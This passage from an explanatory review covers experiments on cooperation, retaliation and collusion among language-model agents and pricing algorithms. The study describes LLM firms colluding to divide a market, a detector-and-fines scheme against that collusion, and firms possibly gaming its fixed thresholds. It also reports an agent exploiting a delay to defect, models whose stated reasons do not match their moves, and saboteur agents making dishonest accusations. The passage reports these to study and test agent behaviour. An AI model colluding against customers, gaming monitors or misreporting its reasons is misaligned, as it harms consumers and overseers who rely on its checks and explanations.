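Contracts did much worse in a busier setting. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 traded three kinds of goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could produce only one kind, losing 1 point per unit, and earned 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two. It could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. All agents could send messages and remembered how past partners had behaved.

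The researchers tested eight sets of rules. In each test, they added 4 saboteurs (simple programs that always cheated) after round 50, 4 more after round 100 and 8 more after round 150. The table shows the average points earned by the honest agents.

| Rule added to messages and memory | Rounds 1–50, no saboteurs | Rounds 151–200, 16 saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
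| Freedom to change trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Under costly sanctions, an agent could anonymously spend 1 point to take 3 from any other. Even before the saboteurs arrived, earnings were 41 per cent lower than with no added rule. Ng and Shen attribute the rule's poor result to agents leaving the punishing to others, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because if nobody had punished anybody, the market should have worked about as well as it did with no added rule. The agents may have spent points punishing one another, or the threat may have discouraged trade.

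Under the complaints rule, a victim gave up 1 point to file a case, which an adjudicator checked against a public ledger. A guilty agent lost 5 points, and the victim received 3. An agent that filed a false or invalid complaint lost a further 2. Filing was therefore worthwhile if the victim had at least a 60 per cent chance of winning. An agent that had really been cheated should have been confident of winning, because the ledger recorded what had happened. Yet Ng and Shen report that defectors were rarely prosecuted, and they blame the fee and the risk of a fine.

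Each contract set a penalty of 6 points for failing to deliver. The agents created 4,817 contracts, but rejected 723 of them and let 725 expire unanswered. Of the 3,330 that came due, 21 per cent were breached. The agents in the earlier study had to agree only once, before a single game, and had no other reason to cooperate. The trading agents needed a new agreement for every deal, and their memories of past partners already gave them some protection. A designer should check how much cooperation repeated dealing already sustains before adding a procedure to every transaction.

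Mediation required only one extra action and had no fee. If both traders used it, the exchange went ahead and neither could cheat. Traders used it for 58 per cent of trades, and none of the remaining trades ended in cheating. Ng and Shen conclude that preventing defection works better than punishing it.

The researchers then tried to undermine mediation with language-model saboteurs, whose instructions they rewrote six times. The most damaging version combined tempting but dishonest offers with accusations that were hard to disprove. For example, a saboteur would cite a real trade and claim that the partner was saving its best terms for somebody else. The ledger could confirm the trade but not the motive. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367, and over the whole game honest agents earned 13 per cent less.

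Ng and Shen ran each test only once, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The first version of the sabotage instructions raised honest agents' earnings by 14 per cent, a change about as large as the gap between mediation and the next-best rule. The much larger gap between mediation and costly sanctions is less likely to be due to chance, but it also comes from only one model and one kind of market.

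### Fines for firms that divide a market

A payment to the victim cannot deter two firms that agree to exploit their customers, because neither firm will complain, so an outside body has to detect the offence. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a system with such a body on pairs of language models that ran competing firms and chose how much of two products to make. Earlier research had found that models in this position often divide the market by each specialising in one product.

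The researchers wrote the rules as a "governance graph", a public file listing each status a firm could have, the evidence that would change it and the consequences. One program monitored output and market shares for signs of collusion. Another applied the penalties, starting with a warning and rising to fines of 35, 75 and then 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A firm that persisted could face suspension, and one that changed its behaviour could regain good standing.

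The study compared this system with two alternatives, no regulation and an instruction that only prohibited collusion. Each condition had 90 runs, spread over six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | No regulation | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
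| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Collusion fell in all six pairings under the governance graph. The prohibition alone had little reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the fines, because firms under the governance graph also received a notice every round describing their status and how to recover it, while the prohibition never changed. A test with the same notices but no fines would show how much the fines mattered. Profits fell by 16 per cent, but this partly reflects the fines themselves, so the fall does not measure how much customers gained.

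Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues choose the penalty using the condition pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that collusion leads to a sanction, S is the expected loss from that sanction and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. This is the deposit condition with no false positives. Firms with different costs will specialise somewhat even when they compete, so a detector may penalise some honest firms. If it catches 90 per cent of colluding firms but also penalises 30 per cent of competing ones, the condition becomes (0.9 − 0.3)S ≥ Δπ, and the sanction must be 50 per cent larger than with no false positives. The researchers set their detector to keep false positives low, but readers cannot tell from the number of fines how many were mistaken.

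Like the detector, the collusion score was based on how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each market was. Firms could therefore lower their score by each making some of both products, while still producing too little and keeping prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds, and propose searching for such loopholes and revising the public rules in response.

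## Testing how language-model agents retaliate

To find out how a language-model agent retaliates, somebody has to provoke it and record what it does. Unlike a contract or a governance graph, it has no file that sets out its penalties for anyone to read. Its owner may tell it to play tit-for-tat, but what it does after a missing packet also depends on the rest of its instructions, the history it sees and some randomness.

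### A forced-deviation test

Suppose the firm that owns relay A wants a language model to operate it. Before connecting A to B, the firm can run a forced-deviation test, in which it makes one side defect once and records the response. The agent should have the same instructions, tools and log format it will have in service, and a simple script should play B. The test has four steps.

1. **Baseline.** The script forwards for 30 rounds. If the agent drops packets here, its drops in later steps may not be retaliation.
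2. **One forced defection.** In a new run, the script forwards for five rounds and drops in round 6.
3. **Return to cooperation.** The script forwards from round 7 to round 30, whatever the agent does.
4. **Variations.** The firm repeats these steps, changing one condition at a time: the error rate, the delay before the agent sees a move, the length of history it sees, the wording of its instructions and the continuation probability.

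The firm should measure how many rounds pass before the agent first retaliates (onset), how many rounds it keeps retaliating (length), what share of B's traffic it drops in those rounds (severity), and what share of runs end with both sides forwarding again.

Some strategies respond the same way to a single forced defection, so a second version of the test, in which the script drops packets twice in a row, is worth running. The table shows when an agent would drop packets under each strategy.

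| Agent's strategy | Script drops in round 6 only | Script drops in rounds 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Always forward | never | never |
| Tit-for-two-tats | never | round 8 |
| Tit-for-tat | round 7 | rounds 7 and 8 |
| Three rounds of punishment | rounds 7 to 9 | rounds 7 to 9 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | round 7 onwards | round 7 |
| Grim trigger | round 7 onwards | round 7 onwards |

Win-stay, lose-shift looks exactly like grim trigger in the first version. The agent earns 5 points when it drops a packet and the script forwards, so it keeps dropping for as long as the script keeps forwarding. If the script also drops in round 7, both sides have dropped, and the agent goes back to forwarding.

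Neither version separates tit-for-tat from contrite tit-for-tat, because the agent has done nothing wrong. To tell them apart, the firm must change one of the agent's own moves to a defection and have the script retaliate once. A contrite agent will keep cooperating after the retaliation, whereas a tit-for-tat agent will retaliate in turn. The firm should also replace the script with a second copy of the agent in some runs, since a script that always returns to forwarding can't get into a cycle of retaliation.

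The results show whether the agent's response would deter a partner. Suppose that after one drop the agent retaliates in the next round in 60 per cent of runs, and in the round after that in 30 per cent. A partner that has gone back to forwarding loses 3 points each time. At δ = 0.8, its expected loss is

3 × (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.64 × 0.3) = 2.02,

which is barely more than the 2 points it gained.

The firm needs many runs, because the same model can respond differently to the same history. If the agent retaliates in half of 30 runs, its true rate could plausibly be from 32 to 68 per cent. If it retaliates in half of 200 runs, the range would be 43 to 57 per cent. All the rounds of one run count as a single observation, because each move depends on the moves before it.

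### GPT-5.2 against people

Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4, a model from 2023, tended to be unforgiving after a single defection, but this result is now mainly of historical interest. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) studied a newer model, GPT-5.2, in a laboratory experiment where 180 people played against the model and 54 played against one another.

Each person played seven repeated games with a continuation probability of 0.8 and payoffs of T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0. These payoffs give a grim-trigger threshold of 0.35 and a risk-dominance threshold of 0.65, both below 0.8, so the conditions favoured cooperation. Some people could chat with the model before every round, some only before the first round of each game, and some not at all.

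| | No chat | Chat before first round | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the person cooperated | 49% | 84% | 85% |
| Games in which cooperation broke down | 64% | 27% | 32% |
| Breakdowns in which the person defected first | 99.6% | 82% | 95% |
| Model's play attributed to tit-for-tat | 90% | 47% | 64% |
| Model's play attributed to grim trigger | 8% | 43% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 almost always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first. Without chat, it nearly always punished a defection, for 2.4 rounds on average, and in about three-fifths of cases it was still punishing when the game ended. People punished in 32 to 72 per cent of cases, depending on the treatment, for an average of 0.5 to 1.5 rounds.

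The longer punishments don't prove that the model was harsher than tit-for-tat, because a tit-for-tat player keeps defecting for as long as its partner does. The researchers estimated that 40 per cent of people always defected when there was no chat. The games also averaged five rounds, so punishing "until the end" might take only a round or two. A forced-deviation test, in which the scripted partner immediately returns to cooperation, would show how long the model punishes a partner that has stopped defecting.

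The estimated strategies have a similar weakness, because always cooperating, tit-for-tat and grim trigger produce the same moves until somebody defects. When people could chat with the model, only about 16 per cent of rounds came after a defection. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the changes in the model's estimated strategy to the histories it faced.

The researchers also report that people kept their promises but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. However, the figure for threats combines those made by people and by GPT-5.2 in the treatment with chat before every round. GPT-5.2 made roughly 544 of those 558 threats, so the figure mostly describes the model. It also seems to include threats made after a defection, in the chat before the next move. If the model offered a fresh start and threatened to punish any further defection, the researchers would have recorded a threat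 it failed to carry out.

At these payoffs, the model could deter defection even if it retaliated only half the time. A person who defects once gains 7 points. If they then cooperate while the model retaliates, they lose 30 points one round later. Discounted at δ = 0.8, that loss is worth 24 points, or 12 on average if the model retaliates half the time. A 0.3 probability of one round of retaliation would be enough. With the relays' payoffs, however, tit-for-tat at δ = 0.8 must retaliate at least five-sixths of the time.

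### Apologies and the next move

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, came closer to a forced-deviation test by fixing the previous round's outcome. They told two copies of a model what each had just done, for example that one had defected while the other cooperated. Each copy then decided whether to apologise, with a message of up to 30 words and a reason chosen from a list. Both saw each other's messages before choosing their next move. The study covered four models and 8,640 games.

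The next table shows what happened after one copy had defected alone and then apologised.

| Model | Defector cooperated next | Victim cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always apologised after defecting and then cooperated, but their victims often retaliated anyway, as contrite tit-for-tat prescribes. The experiment stopped there, so it measures the onset of retaliation but not its length or whether the victim would have returned to cooperation.

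When Claude defected without apologising, it cooperated in the next round only 41 per cent of the time and its victim 46 per cent, compared with 73 and 76 per cent when it apologised. Mistral's apologies were a much poorer sign of cooperation. After both copies had defected, it cooperated 49 per cent of the time if it apologised and 94 per cent if it did not. When it had no earlier history, it apologised every time its partner had exploited it, and all 30 of those games ended in mutual defection.

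The models chose whether to apologise, so these figures don't show that apologies cause cooperation. To test that, the researchers could have inserted or deleted apologies at random. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also offer to take over part of its partner's penalty. After a one-sided defection, such offers led to mutual cooperation when they came from GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but not when they came from Claude and Mistral. A relay designer should therefore check what an agent does after it apologises before giving its apologies any weight.

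### Adding errors

To test how well models prepare for errors, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four of them to write complete strategies instead of choosing moves one at a time. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each of three prompt styles, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into programs. The programs played one another in 1,000-round games with the relays' payoffs. In half the conditions, each move had a 10 per cent chance of changing to its opposite.

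The study then simulated populations of 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. Higher-scoring agents tended to replace the others until only one attitude remained. Each simulation ran 500 times. When all three attitudes started with equal numbers, cooperative agents took over more often than either of the others in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt if there were no errors, but in only 7 if there were errors. The table averages the published results over all 12 combinations.

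| Starting population | Chance of error | Aggressive agents took over | Cooperative agents took over | Neutral agents took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 0 | 13% | 48% | 40% |
| Equal numbers | 10% | 29% | 37% | 34% |
| Two-thirds aggressive | 0 | 42% | 31% | 28% |
| Two-thirds aggressive | 10% | 65% | 18% | 17% |

Without errors, aggressive agents took over less often than expected from their starting numbers alone. Errors removed most of that disadvantage, perhaps because cooperative strategies punished one another by mistake.

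On average, errors reduced the share of simulations won by cooperative agents by 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 13 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an earlier study by Willis and colleagues. The earlier study did not report its sampling error and probably used only 100 simulations per condition. Zúñiga Bolívar calculates that a gap of this size could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.4) and does not claim that the newer model copes better with errors.

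These results come from programs that models wrote in advance. A model that chooses each move during play may respond differently to the same error, so the relay firm should also flip moves in its live test.

### Delaying the response

For grim trigger, a longer delay between an offence and the response always makes cooperation harder to sustain. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) found a less regular pattern in language models. Two copies of GPT-5-mini or of Claude Sonnet 4 played for 60 seconds with the relays' payoffs. Each copy could switch between cooperation and defection every second, but a switch took effect, and became visible to the other copy, only after a delay of up to 20 seconds.

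Mutual cooperation was most common with no delay. It fell substantially at 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. Mutual defection hardly changed, while the moderate delays increased the time one agent spent exploiting the other. Nobody had told the agents to exploit the delay, but in one trial with a 5-second delay, an agent wrote that its partner's failure to retaliate showed patience, and it went on to defect.

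Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the curve to two opposing effects. A longer delay makes defection more tempting, but it also slows the exchange of reprisals, so fewer happen. A simple simulation that combined tit-for-tat with a temptation proportional to the delay produced a similar curve.

The recovery may be partly due to the trials being short. With a 20-second delay, a defection takes effect after 20 seconds at the earliest, the retaliation after 40 and the reply to that after 60, when the trial is over. A feud has no time to develop, though one might in a longer game. The researchers also ran only ten trials for each delay and gave both agents the same personality, described as agreeable, careless and anxious. A relay firm should measure the whole curve for its own agent, with runs long enough for several rounds of retaliation at the longest delay.

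### Showing the agent more history

The three-round window in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments limits how long an agent can respond to an isolated offence. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied this window from 0 to 80 rounds. They tested seven openly available models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game. Copies of the same model played together for up to 500 rounds and were told that each round would very probably be followed by another.

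In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the window grew, sometimes by a large amount. In the other 10, it stayed at 95 per cent or more.

| Model and game | Cooperation with 2 rounds of history | With 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout, public goods | 82.6% | 45.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 51.2% | 9.5% |

Removing history altogether did not help. With no record at all, most models defected, since they had no way to reward or punish anyone.

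Liu and colleagues tested whether a longer prompt might confuse a model regardless of its content. They kept the length the same but replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered, so the content of the record mattered more than its length. With the real history, the model can still see an old defection and the retaliation that followed until they fall outside the window.

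The relays would face the same problem with false entries. If the log wrongly records each relay's forwarded packets as dropped 1 per cent of the time, about 4 per cent of two-round windows and 80 per cent of 80-round windows contain a false entry. With the longer window, an agent that refuses to forward whenever it can see a drop would hardly ever forward. The firm could shorten the window, or mark old offences as settled once the offender has served its punishment.

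Each setting had only three runs, and results with long histories varied widely between runs. The paper describes Mistral-7B's behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma as stable in one passage and deteriorating in another. The direction of the effect is clearer than its size, and the effect may not carry over to the larger commercial models that the study left out.

### Changing the wording

More seriously, the results of all these experiments may depend on how researchers phrase the game. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of identical models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the relays' payoffs. They told every agent to be strategic and maximise its payoff, but wrote this description as a plain paragraph, a descriptive list or a table. In other tests they changed how they framed the game or laid out its history. The table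 gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the agent's description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98 per cent of rounds when given the paragraph and 23 per cent when given the list. The same model almost always opened by cooperating in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, but that experiment used a single set of instructions, so its findings about the model's retaliation may hold only for those instructions. With 30 runs per version, chance could explain some of the smaller differences in the table, but not the largest.

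The effect of wording can depend on the opponent. Switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, compared with 75 points when two copies played each other. For DeepSeek, the effect was smaller between copies than against fixed strategies. Testing an agent only against fixed strategies can therefore understate or overstate how much wording matters in deployment.

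The same researchers, Ye, Cao and colleagues, argue in the position paper *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) that stronger claims need more thorough checks. A study that only suggests a hypothesis needs modest checks, one that claims to explain behaviour needs more, and one that guides policy needs the most. The 76-point shift the paper reports for GPT-5.2 comes from a closely matching experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

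Models may also recognise the prisoner's dilemma from textbooks and repeat textbook accounts of tit-for-tat without applying the same reasoning to a network log. In Zúñiga Bolívar's study, one style of prompt disguised the game as a real-world problem such as a trade negotiation. With equal starting numbers and no errors, aggressive agents took over more often under this prompt for all four models. The rate rose from 2 to 24 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2 to 12 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini, and from 2 to 5 per cent for Claude. The disguise also changed much of the wording, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of familiarity, but it suggests that textbook versions make models look more cooperative than they would be elsewhere.

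The relay firm should write the test in terms of packets and acknowledgements, use its real payoffs, and repeat the test with several equivalent versions of the instructions. If the length of punishment varies greatly between versions, the firm can't rely on the agent's threat to retaliate. It should then move the retaliation rule into ordinary code and leave other decisions to the model.

Instructions can also produce the behaviour that a test is meant to discover. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini agents bid for shares of a resource. Their prompt for cooperative play told each agent to match low bids and to punish exploitation with a high bid in the next round. If an agent retaliates under this prompt, that shows it can follow an instruction but is little evidence of what it would do without one.

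### Changing the chance of another round

If an agent understands repeated games, it should cooperate more when another round is more likely. A firm could test this at the relays' payoffs by comparing continuation probabilities of 0.3 (below the grim-trigger threshold), 0.55 (between the two thresholds) and 0.9 (above both).

There is little evidence on how the chance of another round affects cooperation between current models. In an early version of *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger and colleagues had two copies of GPT-3.5 play each other. Anwar and Georgalos report that the copies cooperated at high rates and that changing this continuation probability made little difference. A model that cooperates whatever the chance of another round may be responding to the word "cooperate" or to a general tendency from its training, rather than to the threat of punishment. The newer experiments on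 chat, delay and memory each kept the chance of another round fixed.

Agents seem to act differently when they know which round is last. Yao and colleagues inferred from their agents' choices and written reasoning that the agents gave less weight to others' payoffs as the end approached, and stopped punishing in the final round because punishment could no longer change anything. GPT-5.2 also escalated further in Payne's simulated nuclear crises when there was a deadline.

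When the continuation probability is low, few games last long enough to test retaliation. At 0.3, fewer than one game in 1,000 reaches round 7, where the response to a defection in round 6 would appear. The script should therefore defect in round 1, because 30 per cent of games reach round 2, where the response would appear. Alternatively, the firm can run a fixed number of rounds without announcing the number and discount the points, as Tewolde and colleagues did.

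### Comparing reasons with choices

The apology experiment gives reason for caution about relying on language models' explanations of their moves to reduce testing. In games where the agents also saw one earlier round, many that had defected alone gave "repair trust" as their reason for apologising or not. Mutual cooperation followed in about 74 per cent of these cases for Claude but only 23 per cent for Mistral, whose cases led to mutual defection 49 per cent of the time. Ufeoshi and colleagues treat this as a mismatch between words and actions, without inferring that the model intended to deceive.

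Liu and colleagues analysed reasoning on a much larger scale, counting words in 378,000 written explanations. Where cooperation survived an 80-round history, the explanations contained more words about the future and fewer about past offences and risk. To test whether this reasoning caused the cooperation, they retrained Mistral-7B on forward-looking explanations from the public-goods game. When the model was given an 80-round history, its cooperation then rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across all four games, including the three it had not trained on.

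This is better evidence than a correlation, but 98 per cent of the chosen explanations ended in a cooperative move, so the retraining may have taught the model to cooperate as much as to think ahead. Adding explanations in the same style that ended in justified retaliation would help separate the two effects.

A firm can check an agent's explanation for retaliating by changing the fact it cites. If the agent writes that it is dropping packets because B dropped one in round 6, the firm can rerun the same history with that entry changed to show that B forwarded the packet. If the agent still drops packets, the entry was not the reason, or at least not the only one.

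## Finding punishment strategies in pricing algorithms

The relay firm tests for retaliation because it wants cooperation to last. Competition authorities also look for retaliation, but they will want to remove any reliable punishment they find, because sellers who cooperate keep prices high at their customers' expense.

Economists use the term algorithmic collusion in two ways. In the broad sense, it covers any case in which learning programs arrive at prices above the competitive level without being designed to. In the narrow sense, which the economist Joseph Harrington uses, rewards and punishments must also sustain the high prices by making undercutting unprofitable. A record of high prices can establish collusion only in the broad sense.

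### A standard market

Many of the experiments use a market from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 each to make, and they set their prices at the same time in every round. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the share of potential customers who buy from seller 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

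The final 1 represents customers who buy nothing. As a seller raises its price, it gradually loses customers, some to its rival and some who buy nothing at all. The table gives the profits implied by this formula per 100 potential customers.

| | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers compete (stage-game equilibrium) | 1.47 each | 22.29 each |
| Both charge what a monopolist would | 1.92 each | 33.75 each |
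| One undercuts a rival that charges 1.92 | 1.66 | 41.17 (rival earns 20.08) |

With T = 41.17, R = 33.75 and P = 22.29, the grim-trigger threshold for the discount factor is 7.42 / 18.88, or about 0.39. These experiments usually use a discount factor of 0.95, so punishments much milder than grim trigger could also work. A single round of competitive pricing costs the undercutter 11.46, more than the 7.42 it gained by undercutting.

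Researchers measure collusion by how much of the possible extra profit the sellers obtain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Sellers that each earn 30 have a Δ of 7.71 / 11.46, or 0.67. A low Δ does not always mean low prices, because profits also fall when sellers charge more than a monopolist would and drive customers away.

### Forcing a price cut

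Calvano and colleagues gave each seller a pricing program that used Q-learning, which estimates from experience the long-run profit from charging each price, given the sellers' recent prices. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate. They usually settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers then ran a forced-deviation test: they made one program cut its price and let both programs respond as they had learned to. The rival cut its price too, and a short price war followed. Prices then climbed gradually back to their earlier level, showing that the punishment was limited, unlike grim trigger.

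A program can carry out such a punishment even if it remembers only the previous round. Low prices in one round lead to slightly higher prices in the next, and so on, so the current price shows how far the recovery has gone.

A drop in the rival's price is not enough to show deterrence, because the response may be too mild. Suppose one seller cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 for one round. The next table compares three responses at δ = 0.95.

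| What happens after the cut | Seller's later loss | Net result of cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Rival ignores it | 0 | +7.42 |
| Both charge 1.80 for one round | 1.03 | +6.39 |
| Both charge 1.47 for one round and 1.70 for the next | 13.89 | −6.47 |

The second response would look like retaliation on a graph of prices, but the seller would gain by cutting its price again. A tester therefore has to add up the profits as well as track the prices.

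Timo Klein also found that Q-learning programs reached high prices, in a market where two sellers take turns setting prices. Each seller keeps its price for two rounds and responds only to its rival's current price. Calvano and colleagues point out that this commitment may make coordination easier, and that real software can change prices much faster. When Klein allowed only a few possible prices, the programs could settle on a constant high one. With more prices available, they increasingly moved in cycles, undercutting each other step by step until one raised its price sharply. In such a cycle, a price cut that follows a rival's cut may be part of the normal pattern, so the tester has to compare the response with what would have happened anyway.

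These programs learn slowly. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, say Calvano's programs needed around 1.5 million rounds to learn, which is almost three years at one price a minute. They also say that when researchers gave trained programs new partners, collusion faded at first but could return after about 40,000 rounds, or four weeks at the same speed.

### High prices that no threat supports

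Several critics, including Ibrahim Abada, Xavier Lambin, Andréa Epivent and Arnoud den Boer, doubt that punishment explains as many of these high prices as it seems to. Programs may instead charge too much because they have not learned that undercutting is profitable.

This can happen when experiments coincide. Identical programs that follow the same fixed schedule of experiments always try a lower price in the same round. When both sellers in the standard market move from 1.92 to 1.66, each earns about 29, down from 33.75. Each program learns not to cut its price, although a seller that cut alone would earn 41.17. Karsten Hansen and colleagues described this effect. Programs that experiment too little can make a similar error without synchronisation, because a few unlucky trials are enough to make them avoid a profitable price.

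Pricing programs can reach high prices without being capable of punishment. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024), some programs in Abada and Lambin's work did so when they could explore only a little, although they stored too little information to carry out a threat. An earlier study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak is even harder to reconcile with deterrence. Calvano and colleagues report that its quantity-setting programs restricted output more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits than when they could have punished one another.

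The main response to the critics is that the result depends on how the programs explore. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues distinguished random from mechanical exploration and reaffirmed that programs exploring at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. John Asker and colleagues found that whether prices ended up competitive depended on another design choice, whether a program also learned from estimates of what it would have earned at prices it didn't charge.

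The two explanations predict different results when a tester changes the experiment.

| Change | If punishment holds prices up | If the programs have failed to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Make the programs care only about the current round, or remove their memory, and retrain them | Prices fall to the competitive level | Prices may stay high |
| Freeze one program and calculate the other's best strategy | The best strategy keeps prices high | Undercutting earns more |
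| Force a price cut, and in a separate run a price rise | The cut costs the seller that made it more than it gained | The rival may ignore the cut, or react in much the same way to both |
| Make the programs explore for longer and at different times | High prices survive | Prices fall |

The extra experiments in the last test can set off real punishments because the other program treats them as defections. The tester should therefore stop the experiments before measuring prices.

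Luo and colleagues used the second test, training many pricing strategies in advance and calculating the best response to each. Some Q-learning strategies kept prices high even against that response, so undercutting them did not increase a rival's profit. Strategies from UCB, a method that favours prices whose profit is still uncertain, often colluded with the partner they had trained with, but a rival could exploit them.

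Luo and colleagues nevertheless found no evidence of credible threats among their pretrained pairs. The two results are compatible, since tit-for-tat can also deter a partner even though its threat isn't credible. A fixed program will retaliate even when doing so lowers its profit, but one that keeps learning may learn not to.

They then asked which combination of starting strategy and learning rule a firm would choose if its rival also chose carefully. When the sellers had equal costs, Q-learning, UCB and language models each had at least one equilibrium with collusive prices. Unequal costs greatly reduced collusion, as did shortening the games between Q-learning programs. Calvano and colleagues had found collusion robust to unequal costs, but they gave both sellers the same kind of program with the same settings. Letting each firm choose its own settings seems to remove much of that robustness.

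High prices can come from programs that punish undercutting or from programs that have learned badly. Calvano and colleagues argue that poor learning is less of a concern because firms would quickly replace software that failed to maximise profit. But a firm may take a long time to notice the failure if its rival's program is making the same mistake and both are earning more than before. The remedy also depends on the cause. Hiding a rival's recent prices from a program makes it harder for the program to punish undercutting, whereas a program that has learned badly may need more information.

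### Petrol stations and stock traders

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted it from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. In local markets with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had.

We would expect this pattern if the programs had learned to punish undercutting, since a threat is of little use against a rival that doesn't respond to it. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, suggest that collusion may need similar software on both sides. But the prices don't show what either program would have done if the other had cut its price. If a threat always deters undercutting, it is never carried out and doesn't appear in the data. Two programs that had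 learned badly in the same way could also produce this pattern, with margins rising only when both were present.

Faster software can raise prices without learned collusion. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed that when one seller can change its prices more quickly than the others, all of them can end up charging more. To distinguish this effect from learned collusion, an authority would need access to the programs, or at least a record of unplanned price cuts, such as those caused by data-entry errors, and of how the rival responded.

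In financial markets, whether programs learn to punish depends on how much random trading there is. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated Q-learning traders that had private information about an asset. If they all trade heavily on it, the price quickly comes to reflect that information and their profits shrink, so they earn more as a group by trading less. When other investors added little random trading, an unusual price was good evidence that a trader had traded too much. The programs learned to respond to such prices by trading more heavily for a while, much as the firms in Green and Porter's model respond to a low market price.

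When there was a lot of random trading, price was too poor a signal to support this strategy. The programs still earned more than they would have under competition, because after a few unlucky losses from trading heavily, they stopped doing it and never learned that it was usually profitable. An authority that looked only for retaliation would miss this lack of competition.

### Optimising sellers without threats

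Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that high prices can arise without programmed threats or algorithms designed to learn badly. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which over time earns at least about as much per round as the best fixed price would have earned against the prices its rival actually charged. The other seller then chooses the most profitable prices it can against this algorithm. It may draw its prices at random from a fixed distribution, regardless of what its rival does.

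A simple case shows how this works. Suppose production is free, every customer buys from the cheaper seller, and nobody will pay more than 1. The second seller picks its distribution so that, for any p between 0.37 and 1, it charges p or more with probability 0.37/p. It therefore charges the full price of 1 in 37 per cent of rounds. If the first seller charges slightly less than p, it makes a sale with probability 0.37/p and earns about

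p × 0.37/p = 0.37,

whatever p is. The second seller can adjust the odds very slightly so that a price just below 1 becomes the first seller's best choice, and the learning program will settle there.

The first seller now sells only when the second charges 1, and earns about 0.37 (exactly 1/e) per round. The second seller is cheaper in the other rounds and also earns an average of 1/e per round. Customers pay 0.74 on average, although competition would have brought the price close to zero. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give numerical evidence that average prices in their model reach at least this level.

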